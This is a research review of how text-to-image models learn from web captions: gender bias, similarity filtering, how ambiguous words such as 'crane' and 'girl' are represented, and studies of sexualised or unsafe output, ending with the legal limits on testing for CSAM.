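The researchers also looked for topics that were unusually common for each combination of gender and race or ethnicity. For a group i and a topic t, they calculated

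log [ P(i, t) / (P(i) · P(t)) ]

This measure is zero if the topic and the group occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they occur together more often. Sports were more prominent for men, and the topics for white women included beauty pageants and pregnancy. The analysis used the AI model's descriptions rather than the original captions, so its results reflect what the pictures contain, as the model described them.

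### How closely models follow the captions

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test whether the images that accompany a word in the training data predict how a model treats that word. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from two published lists. For each word, they found the captions that contained it and kept those whose images showed only women or only men. They measured the dataset's gender bias for the word as the share of these images that showed women. They kept words that occurred at least 100 times, 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other.

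They measured the bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M by comparing each word c with a set of images of women, F, and a set of images of men, M:

d(c) = [ mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M ] / s

The similarity is CLIP's cosine similarity, and s is its standard deviation across all the images. A positive d(c) means the word is closer to the images of women.

They prompted Stable Diffusion with "A picture of a" followed by the word. For each word, they aimed for 100 images that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender, and calculated the share that showed women. This took 742,000 images across two versions of the model.

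The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicted each word's bias in the model from its bias in the dataset. For CLIP, the line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words (R²), depending on which images they used for the comparison, and for both versions of Stable Diffusion it accounted for about 64%. The researchers conclude that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias.

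R² measures how predictable the differences between words are, not how large the bias is. Suppose women appear in 30% of the training images for one word and 70% for another, and the model shows women in 10% and 90% of its pictures. The model has exaggerated both imbalances. If it exaggerated the imbalance for every word in the same way, a straight line could still fit perfectly.

The fit doesn't prove that the captions caused the bias. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to resemble LAION-400M. If the separate data used to train its text encoder had the same imbalances, the encoder could have contributed some of the bias. Separating these causes would require training models on deliberately altered data. Some of the variation that the line doesn't explain may come from indirect links, such as when a word often appears beside another that is strongly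 associated with one gender. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

This is still the strongest evidence from the audits that a model learns the mix of images paired with a single word. The result may not extend to sexual content or age. The labels don't include age, and sexual images may be rare for many words, whereas gender is visible in most clear pictures of people. The researchers tried to repeat the analysis for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with images of people who weren't white.

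### What similarity filtering keeps

Filtering by image-text similarity can change which meanings of a word remain in a dataset. If CLIP associates "crane" mainly with the machine, a photograph of the bird with the one-word caption "crane" will get a lower score, and the filter may remove it. The word would then look less ambiguous in the remaining captions than it was on the web.

*Who's in and who's out?* tested which image-caption pairs a CLIP filter keeps, but did not compare separate meanings of a word. The researchers started with 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the raw collection behind DataComp, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity. Of the captions that mentioned "woman" or "women", 61% passed. Captions with words for gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity words.

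Captions with some words, including "girl", passed more often when they also had a word for women than when they had a word for men. The researchers see this as an example of the habit of calling women "girls". Some of the captions might instead be product labels that list both "women" and "girls", and the pass rate can't be used to distinguish the two uses.

To study age, the researchers ran 100,000 images through Amazon's Rekognition software and analysed the roughly 11,000 that contained a single face. Among people who looked younger than 20, female faces were more common than male ones and passed the filter more often. Above 20, the reverse was true. The filter therefore shifted female faces towards younger ages relative to male faces. The software grouped ages by decade, so the group from 10 to 19 included both minors and adults.

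The similarity filter also reduced explicit text without removing all of it. Among about 400,000 pairs, 4,104 came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as NSFW. The researchers read those captions and found 211 that were sexually explicit, although DataComp had already applied an NSFW filter. Only 11 of the 211 passed the similarity filter. At that rate, 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions would pass in CommonPool's full 12.8 billion pairs, but this estimate is rough because it is based on 11 examples. Five of the explicit captions contained words that suggest youth. The researchers chose not to look at the images, so they could not tell whether those words referred to minors or adults.

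### The missing count for age-ambiguous words

None of these audits takes one age-ambiguous word and counts how many of its images show minors, how many show adults and how many are sexual. For "girl", such an audit would fill in a table like this one with percentages:

| People in the image | No sexual content | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | Ordinary pictures of children | Suspected CSAM, for authorised organisations to check and remove |
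| Adults | Ordinary pictures of women | Adult pornography labelled with a word for children |
| Age unclear | Ordinary pictures of people who could be 16 or 20 | Sexual images whose legality depends on an age that nobody can see |

The argument that ambiguous captions link children with sexual content holds only if two of these percentages are substantial, those for ordinary pictures of children and for adult pornography. If 90% of the images showed children and almost none were pornographic, "girl" would be ambiguous in principle, but training on those captions would do little to make a model associate children with sexual content. A matching table for "woman" would show whether "girl" is linked unusually strongly to sexual content or whether words for women in general are. Auditors could also fill in the table before and after similarity filtering, and separately for captions that mention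 an age.

Most of the tools for such an audit already exist. The bounding boxes from Girrbach and colleagues locate people, LAION's classifier scores sexual content, and software like Rekognition estimates age. A random sample of 10,000 captions would measure a share of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points if the captions were independent. But Birhane and colleagues cite research that found nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en were duplicates, so the captions often aren't independent. Auditors would have to remove the copies first or, because a model learns from repetition, count them separately.

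Age would be the hardest part, because an error of two years can move a 17-year-old into the adult row. Alt-text also describes a whole image, so when a picture shows a mother and daughter, the auditors would have to decide which of them "girl" refers to. An organisation legally permitted to handle CSAM would also have to screen the images before anyone else looked at them.

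## How a model represents a word with several meanings

Counting the images that accompany a word like "crane" shows what a model had to learn from, but not how it handles the word. The simplest statistical account predicts how often each meaning should appear, although real models don't always match that prediction.

### The images behind a word as a mixture

The images that accompany a word form a mixture, with one part for each of its senses:

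p(image | word) = Σ_s p(s | word) · p(image | s, word)

Here s is a sense of the word, p(s | word) is the share of captions containing the word that use it in that sense, and p(image | s, word) is the distribution of images that go with that sense. Suppose 70% of captions containing "crane" refer to the bird and 30% to the machine. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would draw the bird 70% of the time when the prompt is just "crane".

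Other words in the prompt change these shares. Suppose "construction site" is 50 times as likely to appear in a caption about the machine as in one about the bird. By Bayes' theorem, the machine's share becomes

(0.30 × 50) / (0.30 × 50 + 0.70 × 1) = 15 / 15.7 ≈ 95.5%

The bird's share falls from 70% to about 4.5%. A single user would seldom see a bird, but a service that made a million images from such prompts would still draw a bird in about 45,000 of them. A second clue, equally strong and independent of the first, would reduce that to about 930. Context therefore makes the unwanted sense rarer but doesn't eliminate it unless the training data never pair that sense with the other words in the prompt.

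Real models can depart from this calculation. Guidance, which pushes an image towards the prompt, can change the share of images that show each sense. The calculation also assumes that each image shows only one sense, but some models draw two at once.

### Two senses in one image

In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022), Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg wrote 17 prompts that each contained a word with two senses. They generated 12 images from each prompt with DALL-E 2, at the time OpenAI's latest image generator. About 80% of the images showed both senses. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and the sports equipment in 11 of 12 images, and "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both a sports fan and a cooling fan in all 12.

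The researchers chose these prompts to cause the problem, so the 80% doesn't show how often it happened to ordinary users. Most of the words produced only one sense on their own, so the researchers usually had to add a context that suited the less common sense without ruling out the other. In the Bayesian calculation, such a context would bring the two shares closer together. More explicit wording usually solved the problem. For example, "A fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal.

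Words could also affect objects they didn't describe, which the researchers call leakage. The prompt "a fish and a gold ingot" always produced a golden fish, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. "A zebra and a street" produced a striped pedestrian crossing in 10 of 12 images, but "a zebra and a gravel street" produced none. Across ten pairs of prompts like the zebra pair, the leaked feature appeared in 92.5% of the test images and 6.6% of the comparison images.

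When the researchers asked for a tall bird with long legs and a long neck next to a construction site, without using the word "crane", DALL-E 2 drew both kinds of crane. It didn't draw both when they asked for "a bird and a construction site". A learned link between two senses can therefore cause leakage even when the prompt doesn't contain the word they share.

DALL-E mini drew only the more common sense of an ambiguous word, and Stable Diffusion drew both senses less often than DALL-E 2. Rassin and colleagues suspect that these smaller models seemed to do better because they followed prompts less closely. A model that always draws the animal for "bat" never shows both senses, but it also draws the wrong thing for anyone who wants the sports equipment.

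### Senses added together in a word's vector

One explanation for double images comes from older research on word vectors. Early methods gave each word a single fixed vector, regardless of the sentence. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used a simplified mathematical model of text to show that this vector is roughly an average of the vectors its senses would have had separately, weighted by how often each sense occurs. For the example above, that gives

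v(crane) ≈ 0.7 · v(bird) + 0.3 · v(machine)

Such a sum is called a superposition. The researchers tested the formula on artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one made-up word throughout the text, and trained new vectors on the result. With ten pairs and the standard GloVe method, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The similarity was still 0.77 when made-up words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. The formula doesn't require the sense vectors to be at right angles, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) notes, so the vectors of related senses can overlap.

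CLIP is more complicated, because its vector for "crane" also depends on the words before it. In *Schrödinger's Bat*, White and Cotterell (2022) tested whether CLIP's vectors still contain a sum of senses. They used Stable Diffusion because they couldn't access DALL-E 2's internals.

The researchers first checked whether the image network could draw two things from the sum of their encodings. They averaged the encodings of two prompts, such as "cat" and "tree", and generated 30 images from the result. Across nine such pairs, 41.5% of the images showed both things and 3.3% showed neither. They reported only pairs for which the method worked, so other pairs may do worse. Similar things tended to blend. "Cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal, and a completely black cat plus a completely white cat produced one black-and-white cat.

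White and Cotterell then tried to change the sense of an ambiguous word by editing its vector:

1. They wrote sentences in sets of three. One left the sense open ("a crane by the ocean"), one made the bird clear ("a sandhill crane in a nest") and one made the machine clear ("a tower crane in a quarry").
2. They took CLIP's vector for "crane" from each sentence and found how it changed when the sense became clear. This gave them a vector for each sense, v₁ for the bird and v₂ for the machine.
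3. To push a new prompt towards the machine, they edited its vector for "crane", v, and left the vectors of the other words alone.

The edit in the last step was

v′ = v − proj_U(v) + c · v₂⊥

Here U is the plane that contains v₁ and v₂, and proj_U(v) is the part of v in that plane. The edit replaces that part with v₂⊥, the part of v₂ perpendicular to v₁, scaled by c to the length of v₂. The table shows what appeared in 30 images for each version of two prompts.

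| Prompt | Vector for "crane" | Bird only | Machine only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a crane" | Unedited | 24 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| "a crane" | Edited towards the bird | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "a crane" | Edited towards the machine | 10 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| "a crane surrounded by nature" | Unedited | 9 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| "a crane surrounded by nature" | Edited towards the bird | 24 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
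| "a crane surrounded by nature" | Edited towards the machine | 1 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

The edits worked in both directions, though ten images still showed only a bird after an edit towards the machine. In the unedited rows, adding "surrounded by nature" reduced the number of images showing only a bird from 24 to 9, although a human reader would expect the phrase to favour the bird. Perhaps people mention nature more often when a machine stands in it, because nobody needs to explain that a bird is outdoors.

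White and Cotterell conclude that CLIP stores both senses of a word like "bat", and that the image network can draw both because its output isn't limited to one. Translation software has to output one French word for "bat", which settles the meaning. An image generator instead removes noise in many small steps, and both senses can influence every step.

The experiments show clearly that certain directions in the vector control which sense a word takes, but they are weaker evidence that CLIP adds the senses together. Given how White and Cotterell constructed their sense directions, a simple sum of the two senses would point partly towards both. Instead, the vectors from ambiguous sentences usually pointed away from both and only occasionally towards both. CLIP's vectors may therefore have a more complicated structure than the formula for fixed word vectors describes.

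### What has changed in newer models

Systems released after DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion use different text encoders and image networks. Double images have become uncommon. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found no doubling in about 95% of the images that eleven later open models generated from ambiguous words. A model can still draw only the wrong meaning of a word.

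Language models learn to separate a word's senses. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on pairs of sentences that used a word in either the same sense or different ones, such as "space" for outer space and for a gap between teeth. Different senses activated different internal features more often in the deeper layers. Within a layer, the separation was clearest in the attention component, which lets each word's vector draw on other words. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so the encoders of newer image generators can probably separate senses at least as well.

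The information a word's vector holds about the other words in a prompt helps an image generator only if its image network uses it. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* by replacing each word's vector with the average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it had the same position. The averaged vectors kept the word's general meaning and position, but no information about the other words in the prompt.

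Stable Diffusion 3 and two models from the FLUX family then generated images from both the stripped and the full vectors, and an AI judge compared them. On most benchmarks, the judge rated the stripped version as equal or better in at least 65% of comparisons. It rated the full version as equal or better in 70% to 90%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because a tie counts for both. Human judges saw no clear difference in about 60% of cases. The stripped version did worse on long, detailed prompts, where it was equal or better in only 42% to 57% of comparisons.

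Two older models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, almost always failed, scoring 0.2% and 4%. Their image networks relied on the text encoder to work out how the words fitted together, while the newer transformer-based networks can do much of this themselves. The encoder alone doesn't explain the difference, because when both kinds of network used the same frozen encoder, the stripped version was equal or better in 68% of comparisons for the newer design and 26% for the older one.

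Averaging the vectors for "crane" over many sentences should give a blend of the bird and the machine, similar to the fixed vectors that Arora and colleagues studied. A newer image network might still select the right meaning by using a phrase such as "construction site" elsewhere in the prompt. The results don't show how reliably it would do this, because the benchmarks focus on things such as counting, colours and positions.

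### Leakage inside the text encoder

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, traced leakage to the text encoder. An encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each. To find out what a token's vector contained, the researchers replaced the other vectors with meaningless padding and generated an image from what was left. Most of their experiments used FLUX-schnell, whose main text encoder is T5.

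One or two tokens usually carried most of the meaning of a word or fixed phrase. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector for "lic" produced a pelican. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the whole item.

The researchers then checked whether the vectors for one item also contained another item from the same prompt. They compared an image made from the item's vectors in the full prompt with one made from the item encoded alone. If something else from the prompt appeared only in the first image, it must have come from the context. This happened in about 11% of 15,950 pairs of items. Words often need context, but context can also give a word the wrong meaning. The vector for "pool" produced a billiard table in "a pool by a table" but a swimming pool in "a pool by a chair".

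The encoder's design affects which words can influence each other's representations. In T5, each token can take in information from words before and after it. In CLIP and Gemma, the Google language model that the image generator Sana uses as its encoder, a token can take in information only from earlier words. In Sana, one item influenced another in about 17% of pairs. CLIP was harder to study this way because it stores much of the prompt's meaning in a marker at the end of the text. In an image generator that uses CLIP, that marker alone produced a matching image for 62% of prompts, compared with 73% for the full prompt.

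To study serious errors, Kaplan and colleagues needed prompts that are clear to people but that a model gets wrong. They started with 30 examples from Rassin and colleagues and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write more. Human annotators removed any prompt whose intended meaning wasn't completely clear. The researchers then kept only the 110 prompts for which a model had drawn the wrong sense.

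For prompts with a misread word, the researchers encoded that word again with only its immediate modifiers. For "bats fly around a baseball stadium", they encoded "bats fly" and put the resulting vector for "bats" back into the full prompt. They compared this with RAG-Diffusion, a method that restricts each item to its own part of the image. The table shows how often each model still drew the wrong sense.

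| Model | Original prompt | RAG-Diffusion | Replaced vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |

The figures in the first column are high because the researchers chose prompts that the models had misread, so they don't show how often these models misread ordinary prompts. The repair removed most of the errors by changing only the encoder's output, so those errors must have depended on how the encoder processed the word. The remaining errors could have come from the image network or from the vectors of other words, which still contained the misleading context.

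These results are compatible with those of Spingarn and colleagues, who also tested FLUX-schnell. If the image network can recover much of the context itself, a word's vector can lose its context with little harm to the image, and sometimes the image improves.

The repair also works when the prompt doesn't make clear which meaning is intended. For a prompt like "a crane in the field", a user can choose the bird or the machine, and the software inserts a vector with that meaning. The images matched the chosen meaning in 95% of cases. But someone has to notice that the word is ambiguous and choose its meaning.

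Leakage can also carry a social bias. "A businesswoman on a runway" produced a fashion runway, while "a businessman on a runway" produced an airport runway. Encoding "runway" separately removed the difference.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested Nano-Banana, a closed Google model, on the 110 prompts. They couldn't access its vectors, so they replaced the misleading context with a neutral one, such as a football stadium instead of a baseball stadium. They counted an error as leakage only if the neutral version produced the right sense. Nano-Banana leaked on 26% of the prompts, and on 42% of those in which the ambiguous word came after the misleading context. This result isn't directly comparable with the FLUX figures, because the researchers measured leakage differently and had selected prompts that other models got wrong, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to open models.

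### Whether the results apply to "girl"

These experiments mainly use words such as "bat" and "crane", whose senses look completely different. The results may not apply in the same way to "girl", whose uses for children and adults overlap, or to "student", which has only one meaning.

The statistical account does carry over, because it works for any feature that a word leaves open. For "student", the formula can add up ages instead of senses:

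p(image | "student") = Σ_a p(a | "student") · p(image | a, "student")

Suppose 60% of the images captioned "student" show minors and 40% show adults, and "lecture hall" is 20 times as likely to appear in the captions of adults as in those of minors. Adding "lecture hall" to the prompt raises the adults' share to (0.4 × 20) / (0.4 × 20 + 0.6), or about 93%. As with the crane, context makes the other group, here minors, rarer but doesn't remove it.

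There is evidence that models learn mixtures of this kind. "Sailor" has one meaning, which doesn't specify gender. Girrbach and colleagues found that the share of women in the training images for such words predicted much of the difference between words in how often Stable Diffusion drew women. Age could well work the same way, since it is also visible in most clear photographs of people.

Arora and colleagues derived their formula for a word's separate senses from a more general result, which links the word's vector to the average of all the contexts in which it appears. That average doesn't depend on how many senses a dictionary lists, so a fixed vector for "girl" would mix contexts where the word means a child with contexts where it means an adult woman.

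Newer encoders adjust a word's vector to each sentence without needing separate senses. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) describes meaning in these models as a position in a continuous space, where the uses of a word can form clusters or spread out gradually. In *Shades of meaning* (2023), the vectors of words with several related senses were more spread out than those of unambiguous words, and perhaps more than those of homonyms. However, the study didn't establish that vectors further apart represented different meanings.

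The results may not carry over because both the double images and the repairs depended on clearly separate senses. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, measured distances between senses in BERT, an earlier Google language model. Unrelated senses, such as those of "bat", were reliably further apart than related senses, such as those of "chicken". If the child and adult uses of "girl" lie close together, White and Cotterell's method might not find two clearly different directions to edit.

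A word's uses may not fall into separate groups. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) cites research in which the uses of some words could not be divided into distinct senses, and argues that a good model of meaning shouldn't depend on a fixed list of senses. *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015), a thesis, recommends separate representations for the meanings of a homonym but a continuous range for related senses. On that view, a method that separates the meanings of "bat" would be wrong for "girl", whose senses are related.

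The choice of test words is also a problem. Kaplan and colleagues kept only prompts with one clearly correct reading, and Kaskov and colleagues excluded words with one sense inside another, such as "orange" the fruit and the colour. A prompt that says only "girl" may have no correct age, so researchers couldn't count errors the same way or know which vector to insert to fix them.

The mixing of contexts probably applies to "girl", but the double images probably don't. White and Cotterell's blended cats suggest that a model that combines similar uses may draw one person of an in-between age, not a child and a woman side by side. A caption can leave a person's age open, but an image generator has to draw a face that looks some particular age. The training data and the rest of the prompt determine that age if the word "girl" doesn't.

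That would also make the problem harder to detect. Anyone can see that an image with two kinds of bat is wrong, but a picture of a young person looks normal whether or not the user had that age in mind. The experiments on homonyms didn't measure age. A direct test would estimate the ages of the people a model draws for "student" in ordinary scenes, such as a library or a lecture hall, and compare them with the ages in the training images.

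## Whether ordinary prompts bring out prohibited content

In the closest experiments to such a test, researchers asked image generators for people of a stated age. Some early models often produced sexualised images from neutral descriptions of girls. But in a 2026 experiment with newly trained models, ordinary prompts produced almost no unsafe images, even when the training data contained many. Both results can be right, because the researchers used different prompts and the models learned from very different captions.

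### Sexualised images from early models

In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested two image generators that relied on CLIP, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4. VQGAN-CLIP repeatedly adjusts an image until CLIP scores it as a good match for the text.

The prompts were neutral descriptions of girls and boys that stated an age from 12 to 18. The researchers generated 100 images for each prompt and ran them through an automatic classifier for sexual content. At the age with the highest rate for each model, the classifier labelled 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's images of girls and 42% of Stable Diffusion's as sexualised. The rate for boys never exceeded 9%.

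The researchers did not look at the images for ages below 18, so nobody checked the classifier's figures for those ages against human judgement. For a stated age of 18, the classifier missed many images that people considered sexualised. Two of the researchers labelled 200 VQGAN-CLIP images for that age. One judged 75% of the female images to be sexualised and the other 88%, while the classifier flagged 47%. For the male images, the two researchers' figures were 9% and 12%, and the classifier's was 3%.

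The rates show that a neutral prompt could produce sexual content that nobody had requested. They don't measure how often either model produced anything illegal, because "sexualised" covers much more than the legal definition of CSAM. The category included suggestive poses and pictures that left out the person's face, and many of VQGAN-CLIP's images were distorted or cartoonish.

It is less clear that ambiguous words were the cause. The prompts stated an age, which should have settled what "girl" meant. CLIP may still have associated the word with some of its adult uses, or it may have linked women and girls in general with sexual content. Another experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which did not use the word "girl", supports the second explanation. They measured how closely CLIP matched ordinary photographs of scientists, doctors and executives to sexual descriptions and to descriptions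 of the job. Photographs of women were significantly closer to the sexual descriptions than photographs of men in eight of nine CLIP models for business, seven for medicine and three for science.

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) found a similar link by adjusting images until CLIP matched them to a phrase. For a harmless phrase about a successful female university student, some of the 100 resulting images contained partial nudity. The word "university" already suggests an adult, so stating her age more clearly would probably not have helped. Neither study compared "girl" and "woman" in otherwise identical prompts about adults, which could separate the effect of the word from the effect of gender.

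### Stated age and apparent age

The person in a generated image may look older or younger than the age stated in the prompt. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) examined whether this differs by race. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older and more sexually mature than white girls of the same age. The researchers tested Meta's image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5.

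Each prompt described a Black or white girl with a stated age of 10, 14 or 18. The researchers generated 360 images with each model and recruited 192 people in the United States to judge them. For each image, six of these people estimated the age of the person shown and rated how revealing the clothing was on a scale from 1 to 5.

At a stated age of 18, the Black girls looked 2.2 years older than the white girls in Meta's images, 2.5 years older in Stable Diffusion's and 3.5 years older in Playground's. FLUX showed no statistically significant gap at any age. The Black girls' clothing was also more revealing, by up to about 0.3 points in Meta's images and 0.8 points in Playground's. Some prompts contained suggestive descriptions, so the clothing ratings don't show what neutral prompts would produce. The comparison between races is fairer because the descriptions were the same for both groups.

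The annotators may have had the same bias as the models. Castleman and Korolova cite research in which people overestimated the ages of Black children. But this bias can't explain all of the results, because the Black girls in Stable Diffusion's images looked 1.2 years younger than the white girls at a stated age of 10, measured by the same method.

Annotators thought some of the people in the images looked younger than 18 even though the prompt gave their age as 18. Stating an adult age makes the prompt unambiguous, but the model may still draw someone who looks 16. This matters because the American legal test for computer-generated images depends on what an ordinary viewer would conclude, not on the age in the prompt.

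### Unsafe training images and ordinary prompts

The models in these studies differed in their training data, their text encoders and much else, so the results can't show what caused the problem. For *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the share of unsafe images in its training data.

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images. LlavaGuard, an AI model that classifies images by safety, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe. Its nine categories include sexual content, nudity, violence, hate and self-harm. The researchers removed the flagged images from one dataset and duplicated them in others to raise their share. They also made smaller datasets to compare the effect of the share of unsafe images with the effect of their absolute number.

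They then generated 10,000 images with each model, using 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were designed to produce unsafe content. LlavaGuard also judged the results.

| Training images | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe output, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
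| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |

The overall rate rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the share of unsafe training images increased, but the whole increase came from the adversarial prompts. On safe prompts, the rate stayed near 1% and was lowest for the model with the most unsafe training images. Friedrich and colleagues regard the 1% as classifier errors.

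The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Two models were trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the overall rate was 26.2% when these made up 9.6% of the data and 20.6% when they made up 1.2%. Cutting the dataset from 7.94 million to 1 million images at the same share made no statistically significant difference. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse, perhaps because its data were less varied.

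The researchers summarised the overall rate q, in per cent, as a function of the unsafe share p, also in per cent:

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

For p = 5 the formula gives 25.5%, and for larger shares it levels off at about 27%, so the first few per cent of unsafe images have most of the harmful effect. The formula has four adjustable numbers and the experiment covered only four shares, so the close fit is not strong evidence for this particular curve.

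When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 0.9% of the images generated from safe prompts were unsafe. The paper also reports 20.6% unsafe output and describes the rise from 1.2% as a 17-fold amplification. That comparison is misleading because nine-tenths of the prompts behind the 20.6% figure were attempts to get unsafe images.

Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but showed the same general pattern. Sexual content and nudity increased most consistently with the share of unsafe training images. A model three times as large gave almost the same results, and removing the unsafe images had no measurable effect on image quality.

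### What the text encoder contributes

Even the model trained without any flagged images had an unsafe rate of 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that the cause was the frozen text encoder, which had learned from other data. They trained models with two other encoders, CLIP and SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers had altered to weaken its links to unsafe content.

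| Text encoder | No flagged images | 1.2% flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Removing the flagged images lowered the rate by three to four percentage points with every encoder. Replacing T5-Gemma, a Google language model, with SafeCLIP lowered it by about seven.

The small difference between T5-Gemma and CLIP may be due to chance. The researchers trained the T5-Gemma model on the filtered data five times, from different random starting points, and generated five sets of images with each version. The unsafe rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. SafeCLIP's 9.6% is below all of them, so its effect is probably real. However, for both datasets, the first row of the published table has the same five numbers as the first column, so the table may contain an error.

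These encoder figures cover the whole test set, most of which was adversarial. They are good evidence that the encoder affects how a model responds to someone who wants unsafe images, but they don't show that an encoder makes ordinary prompts produce unsafe images, because the safe prompts could account for at most a small part of the 16.6%.

The encoder may not explain all of what remains either. An adversarial prompt can describe a violent scene whose parts all appear separately in harmless pictures, and a good model may be able to combine them. Further training on roughly 3,100 attractive images also raised the filtered model's rate to 25.3%, although the classifiers flagged none of those images as unsafe. The researchers suggest that the model had become better at drawing realistic pictures in general.

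### How far the result on safe prompts goes

*No Safe Dose* is strong evidence against the broad claim that unsafe training images regularly cause unsafe output on unrelated prompts. On safe prompts, a model whose training data included 829,000 unsafe images produced no more unsafe images than a model whose training data included none.

The test could easily have missed a smaller effect. With 1,000 safe prompts per model, a real increase from 1% to 2% would not be statistically significant about half the time. A problem that affected one image in 10,000 would probably not have appeared, but a service that made a million images would produce about 100 affected images.

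An average over many kinds of prompt can also hide a high rate for one kind. Suppose 2% of ordinary prompts describe girls, and a model produces sexualised images for 42% of those, the highest rate Wolfe and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion. If no other prompts produced sexualised images, the overall rate would be only 0.84%. Friedrich and colleagues did not choose their safe prompts for ambiguous words, so their average doesn't rule out a high rate for a few such words.

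The captions may matter even more. About 1.7 million of the training images came from the image generator FLUX, and another 6 million came from a collection with detailed captions. A further million came from Midjourney, another image generator, with new captions by Google's Gemini. (These figures include some images that the final dataset left out.) Such captions probably contain far fewer unexplained uses of "crane" or "girl" than alt-text does. The experiment therefore varied the unsafe images but not the ambiguity that is supposed to connect them to ordinary words. That connection could be stronger in a model trained on raw alt-text, because Girrbach and colleagues found that the training images paired with a word predict how Stable Diffusion draws it.

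The "0% unsafe" dataset may also have contained unsafe images. When the three other classifiers labelled a sample of the training images, they agreed with LlavaGuard on only 62% to 70% of them. Some of the disagreement reflects different definitions of "unsafe", but a filter that used another classifier would have removed different images. This matters more for explaining the 16.6% than for the result on safe prompts, which stayed near 1% even when the researchers deliberately added unsafe images.

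A general safety classifier would miss some relevant errors. If a user asks for a student and expects an adult, a picture of a fully dressed 15-year-old is safe by LlavaGuard's standards. The person shown is still the wrong age, and this error could become dangerous in combination with other content. Friedrich and colleagues state that they neither trained nor tested on illegal material and that their results do not show whether a model can produce it.

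The claim that ordinary prompts bring out prohibited content is too broad. Some early models did produce sexualised images from neutral prompts about girls, but there is no good evidence that ordinary prompts in general do this in newer models. It remains unclear whether particular ambiguous words still do.

### Why researchers can't test this directly

In the United States, it could be a crime to test a model directly by sending it thousands of ordinary prompts about young people and counting the prohibited images it produces. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation without Generation* that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful there and in several other jurisdictions, regardless of the purpose or whether the attempt succeeds.

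A user who wants an innocent picture isn't attempting to generate CSAM, but it is less clear whether a researcher who sends the same prompt to test for CSAM is. The researcher would also have to deal with any illegal image that appeared. Wolfe and colleagues used an automatic classifier and didn't look at the images of younger people, which limited what they could conclude.

American companies face the same difficulty. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that no federal law protects people who test whether models can produce this material. Some states, including Arkansas, have exceptions for testing, but these don't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, proposes a narrow federal exemption, which could cover only a company's employees and contractors to prevent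 offenders from posing as testers. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that the organisation would do more testing if the legal limits were clearer.

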